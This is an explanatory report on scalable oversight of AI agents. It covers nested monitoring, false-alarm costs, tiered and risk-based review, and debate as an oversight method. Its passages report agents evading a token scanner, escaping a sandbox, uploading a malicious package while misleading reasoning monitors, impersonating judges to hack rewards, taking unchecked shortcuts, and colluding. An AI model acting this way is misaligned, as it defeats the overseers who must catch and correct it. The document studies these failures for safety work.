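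If a trusted model is too weak to oversee a very capable one, it could oversee a model only somewhat stronger than itself. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on. This is nested oversight. Engels and colleagues divide the total difference in general ability into n equal steps. The chance of success is the product of the Guard's chances at every step, because a single failure means that a model nobody should trust becomes an overseer:

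chance of success = p(G₀, H₀) × p(G₁, H₁) × … × p(Gₙ₋₁, Hₙ₋₁)

Adding steps makes each step easier but creates more chances to fail. Suppose both slopes are 1, and the final Houdini is 500 points above the first Guard in general ability but only 300 points above it in the game. At equal general ability, the Guard would therefore lead by 200 points in the game. With n equal steps, the Houdini's lead at each step is 500/n − 200.

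| Steps | Houdini's lead at each step | Guard's chance at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 50 | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | −33 | 55% | 16% |
| 4 | −75 | 61% | 14% |

Oversight works slightly better with two steps than with one, but adding a third step makes it worse. Even with two steps, it fails more than 80% of the time.

Nested oversight helps more when the game favours the Guard. If the final Houdini is 500 points ahead of the first Guard in general ability but has no lead in the game, oversight succeeds 50% of the time with one step and 66% with three. If the Houdini is 500 points ahead on both measures, the game gives the Guard no advantage at equal ability, and splitting the task lowers the chance of success, from 5% with one step to 4% with two. Designing a game that favours the overseer may therefore matter more than finding the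 best number of steps.

Engels and colleagues used the fitted slopes and starting ratings to estimate the chance of success in each game when the final Houdini is 400 points above the first Guard in general ability. With the best number of steps, the chance is 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The Debate figure is only slightly better than guessing, since a judge who guesses would be right half the time. The rates generally fall further as the gap in ability grows.

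In Wargames, the best plan succeeds only 9.4% of the time, even though the Guard's rating rises faster with general ability than the Houdini's. At that success rate, the final Houdini must be at least 390 points ahead of the first Guard in the game's ratings. The Houdini's rating hardly changes with general ability, so it must already have most of that lead over a Guard of equal ability. Smarter Guards would reduce the lead, but the first Guard still has to win its own match.

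Even a high success rate may be too low if oversight is repeated. If each round succeeds 99% of the time and a single failure is permanent, the chance of avoiding failure falls to about half after 69 rounds.

The product formula treats the steps as independent, but Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real steps could affect one another in either direction. Shared weaknesses make a panel worse because it relies on one monitor catching what another misses, but a chain would do better if its steps tended to succeed or fail together, since it succeeds only if every step does. If both steps in the 18% example always had the same outcome, the chance of success would be 43%. This assumes that correlation does not make any single step harder, but a Guard that shares the next model's blind spots might well have a lower chance of success at that step.

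The estimates also depend on how well the ratings measure ability. Chatbot Arena ratings reflect what people like in an answer as well as how intelligent the model is, and Engels and colleagues suspect that this explains some of the irregularities among weaker models in the counting game. The games used models available by early 2025, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are much less capable than those of late 2026. The estimates for nested oversight also assume that the fitted lines continue without levelling off.

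The games are much simpler than oversight in practice. The Houdinis misbehaved because their prompts told them to, and role-playing an escape is very different from carrying one out. The backdoors were often obvious to people and were confined to a single short program, whereas a real attack could span many files. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps of oversight. They calculated the results for longer chains from the formula, so no weaker model in their experiments made a stronger one trustworthy enough to oversee the next.

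## How do cost and false alarms grow with the number of agents?

The fourth condition for interaction monitoring is that the operator can afford it. The operator pays for the computing power to read the record and for the time people spend checking alarms. Both costs rise with the number of agents, but how fast depends on whether the monitor reads text, compares pairs of agents or searches for suspicious groups.

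### Text, pairs and groups

Ten times as many equally busy agents produce ten times as much text. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. A person reading 240 words a minute would need about half an hour to read them and check that answer. If 1,200 agents worked in groups of five, and each group wrote this much to answer one question, reading all their messages would take about 120 hours.

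The number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of agents. The 1,200 agents in the July incident could form 719,400 pairs, and doubling the number of agents would roughly quadruple that. The number of possible groups of two or more grows exponentially. With n agents it is 2ⁿ − n − 1, which for 1,200 agents has 362 digits.

A monitor that reads messages has to process only the text that agents send. The 1,200 July agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, so even if each had gone between a different pair of agents, about nine-tenths of the pairs would have exchanged nothing. A shared message board can make the monitor process the same message many times, because every agent that reads a message has a copy of it in its transcript. If all 1,200 agents had read 70,000 messages, their transcripts would contain 84 million copies. The monitor can avoid most of this repetition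 by reading the board once and logging which agents opened which messages.

When a monitor compares every pair of agents, the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. For 1,200 agents, there are 719,400 pairs, so a false positive rate of 1% per pair would produce about 7,200 false alarms. If each agent could communicate only with one coordinator among them, there would be 1,199 links to check and about 12 false alarms at the same rate. This reduction depends on agents keeping to the restriction, and the July agents communicated without permission to talk to anyone.

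In Rose and colleagues' tests for collusion, a program can find the best-supported group without trying every group if the agents' scores are independent. A group's log ratio is then the sum of its members' log ratios, so the best-supported group consists of every agent with a positive log ratio, or the two agents with the highest log ratios if fewer than two are positive.

However, the evidence gets weaker as the number of agents grows. In the earlier example, collusion raises an agent's average score by two standard deviations. Among 1,200 honest agents, chance alone would give the best-supported group a log ratio of about 200, with a standard deviation of about 18. Two colluders would add only about 4, so this test would almost never detect them. Considering only groups whose members have exchanged messages would help, which is another reason to restrict the links.

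### Does a larger team become harder to supervise?

Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, approaches team size through the economics of incentives. An operator cannot see how much effort each of n agents makes, only a noisy measure of their total output. Each agent receives a fixed payment plus a share b of that measure, and dislikes uncertain pay. The noise has variance G(n)σ², where σ² is the basic uncertainty and G grows faster and faster as the team gets larger. The best share and the best team size satisfy

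b = q / (1 + rcG(n)σ²)

nG′(n) − G(n) = 1 / (rcσ²)

Here q is the value of a unit of output, r is the agents' aversion to risk, c is their cost of effort, and G′ is the rate at which G grows. Suppose G(n) = n² and rcσ² = 0.01. Then the best team has 10 agents, each with a share of q/2. If σ² quadruples, the best team shrinks to 5 agents and each agent's share stays at q/2.

Ray proves that the best team always gets smaller as measurement gets noisier. The share stays exactly the same only if G is a power function, such as n². In a second version, a paid AI supervisor can reduce the noise by spending more on monitoring, and a cheaper supervisor makes larger teams worthwhile. The supervisor is most useful when noise is moderate, because a simple automatic measure is good enough at low noise and motivating the supervisor costs too much at high noise.

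These results are about getting effort from agents that respond to pay, not about detecting harm. They also depend on the assumption that noise grows faster than the team. If each agent added only independent error, G(n) would equal n and the left side of the second equation would be zero. A larger team would then always be more profitable, so there would be no best size. Ray's assumption is more plausible when the noise arises between agents, since the number of pairs grows roughly as n², but the paper does not measure noise in any real team.

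### Ten harmful exchanges in a million

Suppose ten of a million exchanges are harmful, and a monitor has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags nine or ten of the harmful exchanges and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in a thousand is real.

Suppose the operator adds a second monitor that reads only what the first one flags, with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. How much it helps depends almost entirely on whether the two monitors make the same mistakes.

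| Monitors | False alarms | Harmful exchanges flagged | Alarms per real case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10,000 | 9.5 | 1,050 |
| Two, independent errors | 100 | 8.6 | 13 |
| Two, false alarms correlated at 0.26 | 2,700 | 8.6 | 310 |
| Two, same mistakes | 10,000 | 9.0 | 1,100 |

If the two monitors' errors are independent, about 109 alarms remain, and eight or nine of them are real. If the second monitor flags exactly the same harmless exchanges as the first, it removes no false alarms.

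The third row uses the formula for shared errors from the previous section, with the average correlation that Gorbett and colleagues measured between models from different families. They measured it on true and false claims, so the figure for transcripts could be quite different. When errors are rare, the benefit of a second check is sensitive to this correlation. In the third row, a correlation of 0.26 leaves 27 times as many false alarms as independent errors would.

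Monitors can also make the same mistake because they read the same misleading text. Anthropic (2026) assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store for Python software, while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic later tried new monitors that read the chain of thought, they missed this incident because the model's reasoning misled them into treating the environment as simulated. A second monitor reading the same reasoning might well make the same error. Anthropic found that such behaviour was reliably caught by its live monitors, which look for things like attempts to escape a test environment. A second monitor may therefore add more if it relies on different evidence.

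### Reading in tiers

The second monitor in this example reduces cost as well as false alarms, because it reads only about 1% of the exchanges. This is tiered review, in which a cheap check covers everything and passes a small share to a more expensive one. If the cheap check costs 1 unit per exchange and the expensive one costs 100, using both tiers costs about 2 million units, compared with 100 million for giving every exchange to the expensive monitor. The disadvantage is that a problem the first tier misses never reaches the second.

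Anthropic's search for further incidents first scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. People would have needed about 1.5 million hours to review them at ten minutes each. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding those four is only weak evidence that the search missed nothing, because Anthropic already knew what they looked like.

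In an earlier and much smaller search in July, Anthropic used an AI agent to find transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, and then scanned about 141,000. The first stage failed because the agent overlooked a set of relevant transcripts, which contained one of the four incidents.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI's continuous monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Running five monitored agents therefore takes about as much computing power as running six unmonitored ones. Classifiers pass anything suspicious to an automated investigator, which can page staff. OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total computing it monitors, so the total computing power it uses for monitoring is unknown.

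Monitoring costs more if the monitor has to follow a long run as a whole. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a scanner that blocked an agent from using a login token. The agent split the token into two pieces, disguised them and put them back together while its program ran. Each step could pass a check on single actions, so OpenAI built a monitor that reads the whole run so far.

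If such a monitor reread everything from the beginning after each of 200 steps, it would read 20,100 steps in all. Checking every 20 steps would reduce this to 1,100, but harm could go unnoticed for up to 19 steps. Storing the results of earlier reading would also reduce the computation. OpenAI does not specify how often its monitor checks.

The faster an agent can do damage, the less delay an operator can accept. In another of OpenAI's cases, the agent took an hour to find a way out of its sandbox and publish its work on GitHub, so a monitor that read transcripts overnight would have been too late. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, which leaves more time to intervene. For the most urgent cases, Anthropic now uses a classifier that blocks an action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, according to its *Improving our alignment and security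 efforts* (2026).

### Sampling and routing by risk

An operator can also save money by having the monitor read only a random sample of transcripts, which works well for discovering widespread misbehaviour but poorly for catching rare cases. If the monitor reads a share s of the transcripts, the chance that it reads none of k harmful ones is (1 − s)ᵏ. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, so a 1% sample would have had a 99.9% chance of including at least one of them. Anthropic's four incidents involved only seven runs, and a 10% sample would have missed all seven almost half the time.

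Risk-based routing has the monitor read a larger share of the riskier exchanges. Suppose 50,000 of the million exchanges involve payments, passwords or other sensitive actions, and eight of the ten harmful exchanges are among them. The monitor could read all 50,000 and a 5% sample of the rest. Those 97,500 exchanges would include about eight harmful ones, while a random sample of the same size would include about one.

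The saving depends on knowing in advance where the risk is. Anthropic had monitored its internal coding agents for some time, and one of its risk reports lists automatic offline monitoring of Claude Code, its coding agent, and separate monitoring of proposed code changes. But the 2026 incidents happened in evaluations run by an outside partner. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations live but had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards.

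Anthropic has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes two offline monitors whose sampling rates vary by type of traffic. Claude Opus 4.6 reads all extended-thinking output from common agent software. OpenAI has expanded its monitoring from the highest-risk Astra runs to all use of Astra.

### Combining weak overseers

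An operator can also use monitors' scores to restrain an agent directly, without asking a person to judge every alarm. Overman and Bayati call their version calibrated collective oversight. Their rule, described in the first section, weighs the agent's own score for an action against a penalty, Δ, which combines the overseers' scores:

Δ(action) = Σ |qᵢ(action) − qᵢ(default)|

Each qᵢ is one overseer's score. Suppose three overseers give a safe default suspicion scores of 2, 3 and 2, and give a proposed action 2, 8 and 3. The penalty is the sum of the absolute differences, 0 + 5 + 1 = 6. One overseer who notices something can therefore raise the penalty alone. But because the differences are absolute, the formula also penalises an action that every overseer considers safer than the default.

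The weight on the penalty, λ, rises after harm and falls otherwise. Overman and Bayati prove that after T actions the average rate of harm is at most

α + ((λ* − λ₀)/η + 1) / T

Here α is the target rate, λ₀ is the starting level of caution, η is the size of each adjustment, and λ* is the level at which the system always chooses the default. If λ* is 3, λ₀ is 0 and η is 0.3, the second term is 11/T. With a target of 5%, the limit is 8.7% after 300 actions and approaches 5% as the run continues.

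This guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces. It assumes that the default action is never harmful, that at least one overseer scores every other action differently from the default, and that the system learns after each action whether that action did harm. Random errors or limited delays in that feedback weaken the guarantee only slightly, but there is no guarantee if nobody ever discovers the harm.

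The method is poorly suited to preventing rare disasters, as Overman and Bayati acknowledge. With a target of ten harmful actions in a million, the same settings would allow up to 21 in the first million. The system becomes more cautious only after harm has occurred, which is unacceptable if a single failure is catastrophic.

Their main experiment used 300 real software issues. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a short, a medium and a long patch for each, and half the time the researchers told it to hide a security flaw in the long one. Ten reviewers running on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each patch, and each reviewer saw only four other files chosen at random. The short patch was the default. The last column below shows what we calculate an operator would achieve by ignoring the reviewers and choosing randomly between the short and long patches, with the same rate of flawed patches.

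| Policy | Flawed patches chosen | Issues solved | Solved by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the short patch | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always the long patch | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to its targets, but the reviewers' judgement added little, since the method solved at most about four more issues out of 300 than random choice would have. The automatic adjustment of λ was more useful. When the share of sabotaged patches jumped from 20% to 80% partway through, the rate of harm stayed within about two points of the target, while the rate under an adjustable majority vote rose well above it.

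The overseers seem to have helped more in a text adventure game with labelled ethical violations. With a target violation rate of 15%, the agent committed violations on 12.7% of steps, compared with 21.5% when unrestrained, and earned about the same reward. With a stricter target of 5%, it committed violations on 6.2% of steps, and its reward fell from 54.0 to 39.5.

### When should an agent ask?

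In *The Oversight Game*, an agent decides when to ask a person, and the right choice depends on the penalties. In one of Overman and Bayati's tests, the penalty is 50 points for an unsafe move and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. If oversight always prevents the harm, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of harm on that step is above 0.4% (0.2/50).

In that test, an agent had learned an efficient route across a grid, and the researchers then put lava in its way. The overseer could detect danger but had no information about the goal, so when it intervened, it replaced the agent's move with a random safe one. The two players learned to intervene on about 28% of steps, and the agent reached its goal without touching lava.

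The paper also proves that if the agent gains by acting alone where it used to ask, the person does not lose. The proof requires a shared measure that changes by the same amount as a player's own value whenever that player changes its behaviour, and it requires that the person gets no separate benefit from being asked more often. The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the person the same reward. The conclusion then follows almost immediately, and the difficult part is making a real agent pursue that reward.

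Small differences in rewards can lead to a large loss for the person. If each player has private interests worth up to κ per step, the person can lose as much as 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight given to rewards one step later. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that is 40 points, close to the penalty for an unsafe move.

Overman and Bayati then trained language models on tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. The agent asked the human at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones. At the same rate, a million safe steps would produce 39,000 unnecessary requests. Another language model played the human in this experiment, and it does not get tired as a person would. Each task contained two or three risky decisions, so the agent might learn to ask less often where danger is rarer.

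### How many alarms can a person review?

When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's agent mode in 2025, it told users that "you're always in control". Passi and Singh quote this as an example of the belief that putting a person in the loop is enough to make agents safe. One way to test this belief is to count the alarms that person would have to review.

A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each alarm can check 48 in an eight-hour day. If the million exchanges are one day's activity, a single monitor's 10,000 alarms would need 209 reviewers. Two monitors with independent errors would need three reviewers, and two whose false alarms correlate at 0.26 would need 56. One reviewer could keep up only if the combined false positive rate were below about 0.005%. If the number of exchanges doubled, that limit would halve.

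Hiring enough reviewers would not fully solve the problem. With one monitor, each reviewer would see a real case about once in 22 working days and would probably come to expect false alarms. At Anthropic, automated monitors checked the environments used to train its models, and human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false positives, which left flawed environments in use for longer. By spring 2026, problems were appearing faster than the company could filter or fix them, and it froze changes for about a month. If reviewers in the example wrongly dismissed a fifth of the real alarms from the two independent monitors, they would catch about seven of the ten harmful exchanges instead of eight or nine.

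Passi and Singh argue that people also need to be able to judge what they see. To oversee a system effectively, they must understand it, see what it is doing, have control over it and have time to intervene. In the systems Passi and Singh observed, developers mostly provided ways to intervene, such as pause buttons and approval requests. Users who cannot interpret the record become "moral crumple zones", people blamed for failures they had no real chance to prevent.

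Their fieldwork in a biology laboratory includes a failure that no alarm would have caught. An agent had to calculate the average speed of a group of fruit flies with a light on and with it off. It used the speeds of just one fly, which happened to be close to the group's averages, so its answer passed the automatic check. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had worked.

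OpenAI's monitor for long runs suggests a partial answer to this criticism. It pauses the session and alerts the user who set the task, who can let the agent continue if the alarm is false. Because users review their own agents' alarms, the number of reviewers grows with the number of users, and each reviewer already knows what the agent should be doing. OpenAI reports no serious evasion of its safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access, but it gives no false positive rate. The approach also works less well if one user runs fifty agents, or if the user would benefit from the agent's shortcut and may therefore approve it, as an employee who wants forty chairs this week might approve a split invoice.

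Passi and Singh want to keep human review, but they want developers to show reviewers the few signs that matter, and employers to give reviewers the time, training and authority to act. A researcher in the same laboratory checked an agent's analysis of walking flies by plotting the positions of the left and right front legs. If the two lines did not rise and fall in turn, something was wrong. A check like this might take one minute instead of ten, so a reviewer could handle 480 alarms a day. But it would miss an error that shifted every label by one video frame, because the plot would still look plausible.

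## How does monitoring interactions compare with debate?

A reviewer with only a minute or two per case needs to know which part to check. In debate, the two opposing AI systems look for that part, because each has a reason to point out the other's mistakes.

### How a debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the simplest version of debate as a zero-sum game between two agents, Alice and Bob. Both see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a person reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true, useful information. The agents learn by playing many such games, after which they can answer questions without a debate.

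Suppose Alice claims that a company's 1,024 invoices come to $3.0 million, when they come to $3.1 million. Bob disputes this. Alice must give a total for each half of the invoices. The two totals have to add up to $3.0 million, so at least one is false. Bob picks a false one, and Alice has to split that half the same way. After ten rounds, only one invoice is left. Alice says it is for $2,000, but the judge opens it and sees that it is for $102,000.

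The judge has checked ten additions and read one invoice out of 1,024. Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting prime numbers. The procedure works because Bob has to expose only one flaw, so the debate can skip everything else. Debate in general depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which has to be tested for each kind of question and judge.

### What the theory proves

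Irving and colleagues studied how much a debate could achieve in principle by replacing the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, such a program can solve only the problems in the class P. If one agent proposes a solution and the program checks it, the two can solve the problems in NP, such as large sudoku puzzles, where a filled grid is easy to check even if it was hard to find.

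With two agents and enough turns, the same program can decide any problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the calculation takes exponentially long. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. In symbols, Alice is right if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

Here q is the question, the x's are the agents' statements in order, and H is the judge's verdict. The formula means that Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until she wins. Nobody could read every possible debate, but if both agents play perfectly, the judge can tell who is right from one debate, just as a novice can tell who won a game between two Go masters by counting the score.

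The theorem assumes perfect play by agents with unlimited computing power, and a judge that never makes mistakes. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and do not expect real AI systems to solve all of PSPACE. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* objects that the honest agent might have to simulate an exponential number of steps. Debate also needs genuine evidence, since two agents cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin.

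In a first experiment, two agents saw a handwritten digit, and each revealed three of its pixels to an image classifier acting as judge. One agent argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% with the pixels the agents chose. The latter figure fell to 74.4% when the lying agent did not have to commit to a false digit in advance.

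### Arguments written for a judge

Debaters make statements only to persuade the judge. In monitoring, the overseer reads messages that agents wrote for another purpose, such as buying chairs. Those messages may be long, dull and full of unexplained references, but the agents used them to do the work.

Debate needs agents that compete against each other, which usually takes training. That training rewards whatever persuades the judge, so agents can learn to exploit any weakness in the judge. Monitoring can start with agents that weren't trained for it, and developers can try to avoid training on its verdicts. However, monitoring has to rely on whatever evidence the agents happen to leave.

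The overseer also has a different job in each method. As *Trustworthy Agentic AI* points out, the judge of a debate assesses the arguments and not the underlying task. Someone who knows no accountancy could therefore settle the invoice dispute. A monitor has to notice the problem on its own, often without knowing what kind of problem to expect.

Debate was designed mainly for training, while monitoring can stop an agent in the middle of a task. An operator could also hold debates while agents are in use, but Irving and colleagues calculate that an agent acting in the world needs one debate per action. The manager in the first section, whose hundred agents take 200 steps each, would need 20,000 debates a day. Reading them would take about 1,250 hours if each were 900 words long. Irving and colleagues suggest that, during training, a model could learn to predict people's verdicts and judge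 most of the debates.

### Judges who had not read the story

In the best-known early test of debate, the debaters had information that the judge lacked. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories from QuALITY, the reading test that Bowman and colleagues used in their sandwiching experiment. Two copies of a model read the story and argued for different answers over three rounds. The judge saw only their arguments and any quotations, which a program had checked against the story.

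For comparison, the researchers used consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, while the judge asks it questions.

| Share of correct answers | AI judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The researchers also made the models more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one a judge would find most convincing. Judges chose the right answer more often when debaters were more persuasive, but less often when consultants were. An opponent therefore seems to make persuasiveness helpful rather than harmful, at least when the judge can trust the quotations.

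Much of this gain may come from the debaters giving the judge evidence from the story, since an AI judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) tested this by adding tasks such as mathematics and coding, in which the judge could see the whole problem. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but on the tasks without a hidden text, it had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. Consultancy is also easy to beat, because half the consultants argue for the wrong answer.

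### Does debate help newer judges?

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed that handicap. A proposer solved a problem and defended its answer, and a critic chose whether to agree. The judge saw everything and decided whether the answer was correct. The table gives the gain over a proposer with no critic, in points of macro-F1. Macro-F1 measures accuracy, giving equal weight to correct and incorrect answers.

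| Debater | Judge | Task | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Visual logic | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Visual logic | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairs of models are too few to establish this as a rule, but a developer could test both conditions before using debate. Later rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable, so a single critique gave most of the benefit with less computation.

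People may gain more from debate than AI judges do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific topics, such as whether "mirror life" raises safety concerns. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated. About half of the participants began with a false belief about the general topic.

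| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The human result is encouraging but modest. There were two possible answers, so a debate that only led everyone to guess at random would have raised accuracy from 41.3% to about 50%. With consultancy, people's accuracy stayed at roughly 50%. The AI judges had less room to improve. Claude Sonnet 4's drop in accuracy was small enough to be chance, but Gemma's was not. All of the AI judges are older than the best models of late 2026.

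Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Having them discuss the case first did not help. *SLMJury* (2026) likewise found that small AI judges did no better after debating among themselves. The best single judge was more accurate, at about a third of the cost.

People also respond to style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026), 369 people judged debates about who was guilty in detective stories. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or a misleading first impression. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it accused the real culprit or an innocent suspect. The study kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric might have less effect. But training debaters to win would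 reward such manipulations.

Experiments with a single persuader, though not debates, bear on whether truth has any advantage in persuasion. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that AI models were about as persuasive when arguing for falsehoods as for truths, unless the listener was already confident of the truth. Truth's advantage was smaller for AI persuaders than for human ones. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate itself on disputed claims, including some about COVID-19. After a debate, people judged 70.1% of the claims correctly, and AI judges imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs judged 78.5% correctly.

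### What happens when models train on debates

In most of these experiments, the models could not learn from the verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style mathematics, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. In the ordinary version, the model played Alice, who submitted a solution, and the judge decided whether it was right. In the debate version, the same model also played Bob, who criticised the solution and received a higher reward when the judge rejected it.

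Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. She did this in about 90% of cases by 30% of the way through training, and her rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, this behaviour did not develop, and accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Keeping accuracy near its peak matters more than raising the peak by two points, because a developer without the correct answers cannot tell when to stop training.

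But Bob also learned to fool the judge. Without a length limit, he won almost every debate by writing long critiques, so the researchers had to limit him to 150 words or fewer. With a weakened judge, he invented quotations and claimed that Alice had misread the question. Letting Alice reply largely made up for the weaker judge. Debate training was also slower, partly because half of it went into training Bob.

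### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

In the invoice example, Bob always knows which half is wrong. Barnes and Christiano found in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often argue in a way that keeps the opponent from knowing which part is wrong. They had people debate physics questions and fixed several simpler problems. For example, if a debater later reinterpreted an ambiguous statement, the opponent could question a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement. But they had no remedy for long arguments that contained an error neither side could locate.

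Such an argument is fairly easy to build. The dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that sounds reasonable and has about an even chance of being true if the main answer is wrong. It then supports that claim in the same way, repeating this many times. The honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. This does not help the judge, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct.

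In the clearest example, Alice claims that a huge number is prime, when it is the product of two primes. Bob can quickly prove that it is not prime, but no known method would find its factors in a reasonable time. Alice divides the numbers up to its square root into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Exactly one of these claims is false, and Bob has a one in ten chance of picking it. If they repeat this with each range he picks, the chance that his range contains the factor after three rounds is one in a thousand.

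In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He gives each of Alice's claims a probability of being true, and Alice has to choose one and say whether his estimate is too high or too low. If Bob has no reason to suspect one range more than another, he gives each claim 90%, while saying that they are almost certainly not all true. Suppose Alice picks a claim at random and says that 90% is too low. She gains 0.1 if the claim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false, so her average gain is

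0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Alice cannot profit from a flaw she cannot find either. In the full method, the claim she picks is broken down further, and human judgement settles the last round. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can keep a dishonest Alice from gaining much on average, with effort they describe as comparable to hers.

An honest Alice must also be able to win, which requires her argument to be stable. This means that if each supporting claim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes is at most ρε, for some reasonably small ρ. For example, suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ = 4. A chain of 100 steps that all have to hold has ρ = 100. If Alice can't find a stable argument for a true claim, the method rejects the claim, which is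 safe but unhelpful.

The guarantees quickly become weak or computationally demanding as arguments grow. An honest Alice's average reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the argument. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this lower bound is only 1/256. The bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims at each level, so going from two claims to ten multiplies that factor by about 17 million. These are mathematical results, not experiments. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the original main theorem.

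Like debate, monitoring has a problem with work that nobody can check, since a monitor may suspect an error in a long proof without being able to find it. But monitoring has an advantage when the agent leaves evidence of dishonesty elsewhere. If Alice writes in her chain of thought that the number is not prime, a monitor can catch the lie without factoring it.

### What if the debaters cooperate?

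A debate protects the judge only if Bob attacks Alice's errors. If the two agree to support the same false answer, the judge sees Bob raise minor objections and then concede. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both agents for being honest, but rejected the idea because the agents could collude on consistent lies. They kept the game zero-sum so that an agent that protects its opponent loses.

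This protection works only for agents that care mainly about winning the debate. In the July 2026 incident, some agents ran experiments that could make them fail their own tasks because other agents persuaded them to. Those agents were not debaters, but they show that an agent may help others even when doing so could lower its own score. Debaters are also often copies of the same model, so Bob may share Alice's blind spots and see nothing to dispute, even if the two aren't colluding.

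Kenton and colleagues tested something close to collusion. They told Alice to give wrong answers and told Bob to defend her wrong answers and attack her right ones. During training, Alice stopped following her instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as in a normal debate with the same weakened judge. This suggests that rewards can overcome a prompt to cooperate. The researchers call the test mild because they did not try models that had acquired a harmful goal in training.

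Collusion defeats debate and text monitoring in much the same way, since the overseer reads words chosen by the agents it is supposed to check. A monitor can still compare those words with what the agents did, and activation probes may give some evidence that the text does not. The judge of a debate normally checks only what a debater disputes, so if Bob never questions the false invoice, nobody opens it. An operator could therefore monitor the debaters too, and occasionally check points on which they agree.

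### Debate and direct monitoring on the same tasks

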